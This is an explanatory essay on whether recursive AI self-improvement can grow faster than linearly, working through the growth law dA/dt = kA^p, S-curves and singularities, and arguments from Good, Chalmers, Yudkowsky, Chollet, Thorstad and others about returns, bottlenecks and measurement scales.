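# Can recursive self-improvement grow faster than linearly, and what do analogies from biology and engineering show?

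## What does it mean for self-improvement to grow faster than linearly?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the systems that follow. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Part of the process is now under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

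Authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no system can do this yet. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does it all, including loops whose gains soon die out. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, blame such differences for a lot of confusion. Some people mean any feedback from AI into AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms that authors have coined in this area since 1965 and found that most never caught on with a second author.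 Ord's broad usage best suits a question about growth because it leaves open how strong the feedback is.

People disagree about whether self-improvement can grow faster than linearly. One side expects each improvement to speed up the next, so that progress keeps accelerating. Sceptics answer that all known growth is sub-linear or eventually becomes so. "Linear" has at least three meanings in this argument, and a claim that is true under one can be false under another.

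### The quantities in the dispute

Capability, written A below, is what an AI system can do, expressed as a number. There is no agreed way to assign that number. One common measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines capability more narrowly, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. He also writes that the underlying level of technology "has no natural units", which matters because growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another.

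Companies use compute, the computing power available for AI work, to train new models, run finished ones and carry out experiments. An author who assumes "fixed compute" may mean only one of these uses. Tadepalli's model, for example, covers the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. By the paper's simplest measure, the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements,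 which let a new system do the old tasks with less compute or data, from capability improvements, which let it do tasks that earlier systems could not do or did worse. Ideally A would include both, but they concede that it is unclear how a single number should weigh one against the other.

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input, with other inputs fixed. If Y = X^a, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is a. With a = 0.75, one per cent more X gives about 0.75 per cent more Y, and doubling X multiplies Y by about 1.7.

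### Three meanings of "linear"

Growth is linear over time when a system's capability rises by the same amount every year, so a graph of capability against time is a straight line. It is faster than linear over time when the yearly gains get larger and the graph bends upward. Most people probably picture this when they hear "faster than linear."

A different graph plots the rate of growth against the current level of capability. Growth is linear in the level when this graph is a straight line through the origin, which means a system twice as capable gains twice as much per year. A savings account grows this way. At five per cent interest, 100 pounds earns 5 pounds in a year and 200 pounds earns 10. Because the gains compound, growth that is linear in the level is exponential over time, which is much faster than linear.

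Economists often mean another relation, between output and input. Research is linear in its input if twice the research effort yields twice the improvement, and sub-linear, with diminishing returns, if it yields less. In a self-improving system, the output also increases the input. Suppose that research accumulates at a rate proportional to capability, and that capability is the square root of all the research done so far. Each doubling of capability then requires four times as much accumulated research, so returns diminish. But the more capable system also does research faster, and the two effects cancel exactly, so capability grows linearly over time. If capability is instead the 0.8 power of accumulated research, returns still diminish, but capability eventually grows as the fourth power of time. If returns are strictly proportional, capability grows exponentially.

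### The growth law

One equation covers most of these cases. Ord takes it as the common starting point of recent models:

dA/dt = k A^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k scales that rate, and the growth exponent p determines how it depends on the current level of capability. (Ord calls this exponent r, which elsewhere denotes the returns to research.) When p = 1, the rate is linear in the level. When p = 0, the rate does not depend on the level, so capability grows linearly over time.

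If A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year, the solution for any p other than 1 is A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)). The table gives some values.

| p | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | Percentage growth rate | Path over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | falls | slower than a straight line |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | falls | straight line |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 | falls | quadratic |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 9.4 | falls | fourth power of time |
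| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | constant | exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | none: infinite after 2 years | rises | hyperbolic |

The row for p = 0.75 explains much of the disagreement. Capability there gains 1 unit a year at the start and 5.4 units a year after three years, so growth is faster than linear over time. Over the same three years, the percentage growth rate drops from 100 per cent to 57 per cent. Growth is sub-linear in the level of capability, because doubling capability less than doubles the yearly gain. A sceptic can therefore call this system sub-linear and an enthusiast can call it faster than linear, and both are right, though they may not notice that they agree about every number. Growth that is sub-linear in this sense can still be fast. After ten years, the system with p = 0.75 stands at 150 times its starting level, against 11 times for linear growth and about 22,000 times for exponential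 growth.

The exponent p is the elasticity of the growth rate dA/dt with respect to A. Cunningham and colleagues use this elasticity to sort growth into three regimes. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A. They call this accelerating growth self-sustaining when it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware.

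They also show that when capability feeds back by several routes, the elasticities of the routes add. Suppose a one per cent improvement in algorithms makes further discoveries 0.5 per cent faster directly, by giving researchers more to build on, and another 0.8 per cent faster through more capable AI researchers. Each route alone has diminishing returns, but the total elasticity is 1.3, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. Evidence of diminishing returns along one route is therefore not enough to determine p for the whole loop.

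A large k can matter as much as a large p, at least to the people living through it. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. In the law above, if k were ten times larger, the values reached after three years would be reached in about sixteen weeks. So even a system that is sub-linear in the level could improve faster than institutions can keep up with.

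### Growth that levels off and growth that blows up

Real exponentials run into limits. The standard description is logistic growth, which subtracts a small braking term from the exponential law:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. The braking term has little effect while A is far below K, but as A approaches K it cancels the growth, and the curve flattens into an S. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same start as before, logistic growth reaches 19.7 after three years and 957 after ten, while pure exponential growth reaches 20.1 and about 22,000. Someone who had only the first three years of data, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell the two curves apart. A period of exponential growth therefore does not rule out a ceiling, and someone confident that a ceiling exists cannot infer from that alone how high it is.

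When p stays above 1, the law produces hyperbolic growth, a form of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years, the next 0.41 and the one after that 0.29. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take exactly two years in total. Capability therefore passes every finite level before two years are up, and mathematicians call the two-year point a finite-time singularity.

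The date of the singularity depends heavily on p. With p = 1.01, the singularity is a hundred years away, and capability after three years is 21.0, close to the exponential's 20.1. So a growth exponent slightly above 1 is a long way from an explosion in practice, though mathematically it belongs to the same class as p = 1.5.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Because every p above 1 leads to a singularity, it is tempting to treat super-exponential growth and a singularity as the same thing. Ord shows that the equivalence is an accident of using a power of A. His counterexample is

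dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm and A must start above 1, since log 1 = 0 and nothing would grow. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of log A, which increases without limit as A increases, so the growth is super-exponential. But the logarithm of A now obeys the ordinary exponential law, and an exponential is finite on every date. The full solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, with time in years, capability passes 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It never reaches infinity.

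The general test for whether A reaches infinity in finite time is to add up the time each small step upward takes. If A grows at rate f(A), a step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A^1.5 and a starting level of 1, the integral is 2, so the singularity comes after two years. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

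Ord suggests this case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. He notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003 and preferred it partly because it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks this zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow as long as improvement is continuous.

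The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, had already named the two outcomes. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but output stays finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Rising growth rates alone are not enough to tell which type is under way. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and kept to that pattern forever, its growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would still be finite on every date.

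### Why a singularity is not a forecast of infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite. The economic modeller David Roodman fitted a super-exponential equation to the history of world output and wrote of the explosion it implied, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." According to Chan and colleagues, capability will stay finite because researchers must solve some problems in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and progress will eventually meet computational and physical limits. A loop whose cycles have a minimum length also cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

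The equation must stop describing the world before it reaches its singularity. Physicists treat singularities in their models in much the same way, and a model that eventually fails can still be right about earlier times. With p = 1.5, capability reaches 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99. If the law broke down at that point, less than four days before the singularity, capability would still have risen 40,000-fold without becoming infinite. If it broke down at a level of 3 or 4, no one would call the growth an explosion. The mathematics doesn't determine whether an early or a late breakdown is more likely. Chan and colleagues also advise caution about the equations themselves, because economists have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

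Some measures are an exception because they could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. At that same point, the percentage of correct answers would simply reach 100.

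## Why might a system that improves itself escape the limits on other growth?

The growth law allows any value of p, so anyone who expects an intelligence explosion needs a reason to think p is high for self-improving AI in particular. Most of the proposed reasons develop I. J. Good's 1965 argument.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He assumed that people can build one and that designing machines is an intellectual activity. It follows that the machine is better at designing machines than any person is. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds in *The Singularity* that if people designed the first machine, and it can design a better machine than people can, then it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each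 machine after that.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because "better" could mean only slightly better, and Good set no limit on how long each new design might take.

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a baby Newton. People would teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which a note defines as far faster than anything that has happened in any science before. A large k is enough to meet that definition, whatever the value of p. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also considered that machines might hit a ceiling below the level of gifted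 people, but he guessed that they wouldn't, without giving much argument.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers supposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds and the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If each new machine does the same, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers.

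Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version applies to any capacity, as long as more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming ability. He leaves open whether other abilities that people care about would rise along with it.

If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time, growth is only exponential (p = 1). For the percentage growth rate to rise, each generation must either make a larger percentage gain than the last or arrive sooner. Chalmers treats faster arrival as a separate "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and also twice as fast, and the first design takes two years, the next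 takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, almost entirely because of the increase in speed.

The proportionality thesis may also be false. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, for a total gain of about 21 per cent. In an intermediate case, every generation adds the same amount, 10 per cent of the original level. The percentage gains still shrink, but growth never stops. After 100 generations the system stands at 11 times its starting level, compared with almost 14,000 times if each generation had improved on the last by 10 per cent.

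Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replies that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this evidence is far too weak. It is a single observation from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work. And the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not obviously small.

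These criticisms seem right. Chalmers's fallback is that the thesis need only hold for some class of systems and over a limited number of steps, perhaps 100. The Turing example doesn't support even this much more modest claim, because one step is little evidence about the next 99. Chalmers also concedes that the argument could fail on a different scale of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one, so the premise means little until someone says how to measure the capacity.

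### Yudkowsky's difference in kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats Good's argument as a question about return on investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster processors or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment". They are close to what engineers call loop gain, meaning how much further improvement a small improvement produces after one trip round a feedback loop.

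Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", the gain is below 1. Suppose that work w improves the AI by only log(w), which the AI then adds to its next effort. With w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, and repeated reinvestment raises it only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", the gain is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially and gradually speeds up that growth, a view he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", the gain is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest quickly, for instance by rewriting its software, without waiting for a new chip factory.

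Yudkowsky argues that the growth curve of a self-improving AI should lie "sharply above" the human one. Agriculture, science and computers each produced gains that led to further gains, but nobody could use them to build a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in the brain's circuits. Scientists in 1950 knew far more than those in 1650, but their brains were much the same. Evolution had a similar limitation, since the human brain it produced did little to improve natural selection. An AI that rewrites its own reasoning would change the process that produces the improvements, which stayed nearly fixed in both earlier cases.

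The difference he identifies is real and is simple to express in the growth law. When capability feeds back by several routes, p is the sum of their elasticities. Self-rewriting opens a route that human science lacked, so it raises p if it helps at all and the other routes stay the same. But the new route could add 0.05 to p or it could add 1, and we cannot infer which from the history of human science, because the route was closed then.

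### What self-rewriting could change in the growth law

An AI that rewrites its own reasoning could raise k, raise p, or shorten the cycle time, which is how long an improvement takes to make the AI better at research.

The table compares a large rise in k with a moderate rise in p. All three systems start at A = 1.

| Years | p = 0.75, k = 1 | p = 0.75, k = 10 | p = 1.25, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
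| 1 | 2.4 | 150 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 5,220 | 256 |
| 3.6 | 13 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3.9 | 15 | 13,400 | 2.6 million |

The system with the larger k is far ahead for most of the period, but its percentage growth rate falls throughout, from 1,000 per cent a year at the start to 100 per cent when it reaches 10,000. The growth rate of the system with the larger p rises from 100 per cent to 1,000 per cent, and its model breaks down at four years. Raising k gives a very large burst of growth, but only raising p above 1 gives lasting acceleration.

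Halving the cycle time once doubles k but does not change p. If the cycle keeps getting shorter as capability rises, p goes up. For example, p = 2 when each cycle raises A by the same percentage and takes a time proportional to 1/A. So a single rewrite, however large its effect, does not produce lasting acceleration, which requires rewrites to keep making later ones quicker or more productive.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Thorstad examines, the philosopher Nick Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort put into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the design work itself and its effort is proportional to A. If recalcitrance stays constant, p = 1. If it falls as 1/A, p = 2 and growth is hyperbolic. If it rises as the square root of A, p is only 0.5.

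Bostrom supports the hyperbolic case with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capability doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that semiconductor research grew enormously over the period, and that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. Without those two assumptions, the historical case for p = 2 fails. The formula still holds, and under it a defender of explosive growth must show that improvement gets no harder as the system improves, or that its difficulty grows more slowly than the system's own effort. The second condition is enough for faster-than-linear growth, but the percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls.

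### Logarithmic returns

A feedback loop can run forever and still produce almost no acceleration. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, published a series of sceptical posts on the singularity in early 2018, one of which gives a clean example:

dA/dt = log A

The more intelligent the machine, the faster it improves, as Good said. But after a long time T, its intelligence grows only like T log T. Starting from A = 2, with time in years and the natural logarithm, it reaches about 23 after ten years, 495 after a hundred and 7,800 after a thousand. The yearly gain rises only from 0.7 to 9 over the thousand years, so growth is only slightly faster than linear. Its effective exponent is 1/log A rather than a constant p, and falls towards zero as A rises.

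The example shows that Good was wrong to say "unquestionably". It also shows that growth depends heavily on the form of the feedback. Ord's super-exponential equation, dA/dt = A log A, differs from the Princeton equation only by a factor of A, which makes the logarithm set the yearly percentage gain instead of the absolute gain.

The post uses computer chess to argue that machine design might follow the slow equation. Ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially. But an extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chess can therefore show that a logarithmic relation is possible, but it doesn't establish what relation holds between a machine's intelligence and its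 skill at designing machines. The post acknowledges that nobody knows, but calls diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible".

The same post is less convincing when it argues that growth can't be faster than exponential because nothing can literally become infinite. Growth under Ord's equation is faster than exponential and stays finite.

### Hard problems and large advantages

Another objection draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing power needed to solve a problem rises with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a machine only about 1.4 times as intelligent as them (the square root of 2), or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Naam concludes that this would not be enough for runaway self-improvement.

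Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent machine with almost no effort. In Naam's arithmetic, each designer starts from nothing. If research instead accumulates and speeds up in proportion to capability, the square law gives linear growth over time rather than decline, though linear growth is hardly an explosion.

Branwen argues more broadly that hard problems need not stop an AI from gaining a large advantage over people. Theorems about hard problems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, and an approximate answer is often nearly as good. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a famously intractable problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Two solvers facing the same scaling law can also differ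 enormously in speed. And small advantages add up. By Branwen's calculation, the chess program Komodo, at its 2016 rating, would win about 94 per cent of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

These arguments are persuasive against the claim that AI can never get far ahead of people. They are less relevant to whether the loop accelerates, because a machine could outclass people in every field while improving at a constant rate. Branwen's other way around a hard problem is to use much more computing power, but this counts towards self-sustaining acceleration only if the AI's own work produces that power.

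### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep learning library, argues that improving a system's brain can't raise its intelligence indefinitely. In his view, intelligence exists only within a body, a culture and a set of problems. Children who grow up outside human society don't develop normal human abilities, and a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output.

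In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but he sees no reason why it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, passed all human players in three days without studying any human games. Humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, but only humans have walked on the Moon. So the need for experience sets some limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show that the limit is near the human level.

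This answers the claim that an explosion is impossible, but Go is a favourable example because its whole environment is a short list of rules that a computer can simulate millions of times. To find out whether a new training method works, an AI usually has to train a model with it, and thinking faster does not shorten the training run. How much Chollet's point matters for recursive self-improvement therefore depends on how heavily AI research relies on slow or costly experiments.

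Chollet also rejects the idea that the improver used to stay fixed. He says that civilisation designs AI using books, mathematics and computers that it has been improving for centuries, and that this loop has produced only linear progress. He adds that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky calls that last claim startling. He imagines speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold while their experiments still run on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster.

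If he's right, brains are a major bottleneck, but his guess also implies steep diminishing returns. A 50-fold gain from a thousandfold speed-up is an average elasticity of about 0.57, so this route alone would leave p well below 1. The total would depend on what the other routes add and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### Bottlenecks and the burden of proof

Thorstad argues against the singularity, by which he means a sustained period of exponential or hyperbolic growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim starts with a low probability, and that a few suggestive considerations cannot raise it very far. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down. One is that good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the easy ones have been caught. He thinks this difficulty comes from the problems themselves,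 so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it.

Another reason is bottlenecks, which are inputs that the loop does not increase and that other inputs cannot fully replace. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest necessary part allows. Suppose only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. Making that part ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making it a hundred times faster gives a factor of 9.2. No improvement to that part can speed up the whole more than tenfold. In the growth law, the bottleneck lets k rise at most tenfold, and further gains in the fast part add less and less to p.

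Yudkowsky also addresses this objection in his reply to Chollet. He argues that intelligent agents look for ways round their bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. This is a fair answer to Thorstad's stronger claim that one bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion, since the AI would have to be unable to widen or avoid that bottleneck. But it doesn't answer his weaker claim that bottlenecks slow growth, since people took centuries to get round some of theirs.

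Chalmers thinks that sceptics should say which obstacle they expect to stop the process, and that proponents should show that the obstacles will not stop it. Thorstad has done what Chalmers asks of sceptics, but proponents have so far done less to meet their burden of proof. How much they must show depends on their claim. To show that AI makes progress faster than linear over time, they need only show that AI's growing contribution outpaces the growing difficulty of the work. Showing that p will stay at or above 1 while capability rises a thousandfold requires much more evidence, and none of the general arguments comes close to providing it.

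If Good's premises are true, his argument establishes that there is a feedback loop. The premises hold equally for a line of machines that gains 10 per cent every time and for one whose gains keep halving until they have added 21 per cent in all.

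## Is all known growth sub-linear?

Because the general arguments leave p open, many sceptics turn to the historical record. They argue that if nothing has ever grown the way an intelligence explosion requires, self-improving AI is unlikely to be the first. The bluntest form of this argument is that all known growth is sub-linear. The best-known sceptics don't go that far, but several come close.

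Ed Felten, the computer scientist who wrote Princeton CITP's posts on the singularity, makes the most general claim. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he writes that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially. He also calls exponential growth very common, so he doesn't think growth is sub-linear over time. In a passage that MIRI's reply quotes, Chollet claims only that self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement", where sigmoidal means S-shaped. Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have led at best to linear gains in performance. Other sceptics hold that every exponential is the start of an S-curve. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* (Culpepper, 2015) attributes this view of technological progress to Theodore Modis, a critic of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts.

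The table restates each claim under each of the three meanings of "linear". "Harmless" means an intelligence explosion could still happen even if the claim is true.

| Claim | Over time | In the level | Output against input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITP: almost nothing is super-exponential | Allows growth much faster than a straight line | p is at most 1: true of most cases, false as a universal rule | No claim |
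| Chollet: linear or S-shaped | A straight line: false as a rule. An S-curve: harmless if the ceiling is high | p is near 0, or growth slows near a ceiling: the same verdicts | Diminishing returns: often true, harmless alone |
| Thorstad: more computing buys little | Performance rises in a straight line: true on the scores he cites | Leaves p open, since feedback has other routes | Diminishing returns: true on those scores, harmless alone |
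| Every exponential bends | Faster than linear until the bend: true, harmless if the ceiling is high | Growth slows eventually: true, harmless if the ceiling is high | No claim |

### Which claims are true

Some known growth is faster than linear. An investor who earns a steady percentage and reinvests it, for example, gets exponential growth, which follows the rule X(t + 1) = a × X(t) with a above 1. Chollet writes that no complex real-world system follows this rule, but his own examples of self-improving systems include personal investing, where having more money lets a person make more money. Yudkowsky replies that a glance at world GDP refutes Chollet. If Chollet means only that no system follows the rule forever, he is right, but that is the S-curve claim.

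Chollet's case is stronger for science. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracies. Neither has a unit for progress in physics, so "linear" is an informed impression, though a plausible one. It makes science the most worrying precedent for people who expect an intelligence explosion, because science resembles AI research more closely than investing does.

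Felten's claim, which concerns growth in the level, has exceptions. Paul Christiano, commenting under the post, notes that the yearly growth rate of the human population rose from about 0.001 per cent to about 1 per cent over its history. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) describes a statistical analysis of six long records of technological progress, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the analysis rejects a plain exponential but can't reject super-exponential growth with shrinking doubling times. Failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it, and according to the same analysis, hyperbolic growth must break down before its singularity. These cases still refute a universal rule, though "virtually nothing" may be a fair description of how rare such growth is.

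### Diminishing returns come in different strengths

Thorstad relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used rose exponentially, while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows sub-linearly with computing capacity, and infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing.

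Sub-linear returns don't always mean that exponential growth requires super-exponential inputs, because "sub-linear" covers both power laws and logarithms. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. If intelligence is the square root of computing power, returns diminish, but intelligence still grows exponentially, doubling every four years. If intelligence is the logarithm of computing power, it gains the same fixed amount every two years, and exponential growth would require super-exponential inputs.

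The difference becomes very large over a long period. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. He doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would disagree. Under a square-root law, they would have become about 5,700 times more intelligent. Under a logarithmic law, their intelligence would have risen by 25 equal steps, one for each doubling of the transistor count. We can't tell from his objection to proportional growth which of these two laws is closer to the truth.

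Thompson's results look logarithmic on the scores the survey used, but they concern only one input. Cunningham and colleagues showed that several routes with diminishing returns can together produce a p above 1. Thorstad's evidence therefore lowers the likely value of p but doesn't settle whether it exceeds 1.

### An S-curve can contain an explosion

Everyone in the dispute accepts that growth must eventually stop. The essay *The future of growth* uses physicist Seth Lloyd's calculations of the theoretical limits to computation to argue that today's exponential growth must end relatively soon. Yudkowsky agrees that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and will eventually run out of atoms. But he calls it a fallacy to conclude that bounded growth is harmless, since a supernova isn't infinitely hot but still kills anyone nearby.

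A distant ceiling barely slows early growth. Logistic growth that starts at 1, with k = 1 per year and a ceiling of 10,000, reaches 1,000 after 7.0 years, while a pure exponential gets there after 6.9. The ceiling delays the first thousandfold rise by less than six weeks. Two proponents whom Thorstad quotes say an explosion requires growth to at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. If the curve starts at the human level, a ceiling of 10,000 allows all of that growth before the curve levels off, but a ceiling of 10 would rule it out.

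The same holds for faster growth. Ord expects hyperbolic growth to stop fitting the facts sooner than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

An explosion also requires fast growth before the curve bends. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take about twenty years. The S-curve claim doesn't specify how fast growth is before the bend or how high the ceiling is, so it gives little reason to expect an explosion or rule one out.

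### One record, two descriptions

Whether growth counts as linear often depends on the scale. In computer chess, for example, progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Felten writes in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that the best programs have historically gained about 50 Elo points a year. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the game points against them, however high or low their ratings.

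The odds grow exponentially because, as Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. If one player is three times as strong as another, the odds of winning are three to one. At fifty Elo points a year, a program's strength rises by 33 per cent a year and doubles about every 2.4 years. Over thirty years, the program gains 1,500 points and becomes about 5,600 times as strong. Linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in strength predict the same odds for every match.

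Felten accepts the equivalence and adds that any linear measure can be made exponential by exponentiating it, and turned back by taking the logarithm. He prefers Elo because chess officials chose it for rating human players, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts those players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for organising tournaments, but they don't show that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence, let alone in the ability to design machines.

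The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's argument. If Elo rises with the logarithm of computing power, then strength rises as a power of computing power. The chess evidence supports both descriptions, and if computing power grows exponentially, so does strength.

A commenter on the post, Sami Liedes, goes further and argues that only the ranking of players is real and any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten replies that this is arguably right for chess, but that many AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. He develops the idea in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. Error rates have a plain meaning, but the size of an improvement still depends on how it is expressed. A system that goes from 90 to 99 per cent correct has raised its score by a tenth, but it makes a tenth as many errors and averages ten times as many tasks between them.

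The Epoch Capabilities Index raises the same problem for AI as a whole. If the index rose by 15 points a year, from 100 to 145 in three years, its graph would be a straight line and its yearly percentage gain would fall from 15% to 11.5%. But if each score were replaced with 2 raised to the power of the score divided by 15, the new measure would double every year. A sceptic could cite the first measure and an enthusiast the second, even if they agreed on every model's test results.

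Thorstad challenges his opponents to supply a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon now meets this challenge, though the metric has a peculiarity. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps super-exponential.

### How a time horizon can become infinite

Suppose an AI system has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. The table shows how its time horizon grows as that chance falls.

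| Chance of failing in an hour | Success on a one-hour task | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

In the last row, the only change is that the system has stopped failing. Ord compares METR's measure to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, and warns that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still learn inefficiently or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. He also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself rapidly shorten research cycles, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast it works.

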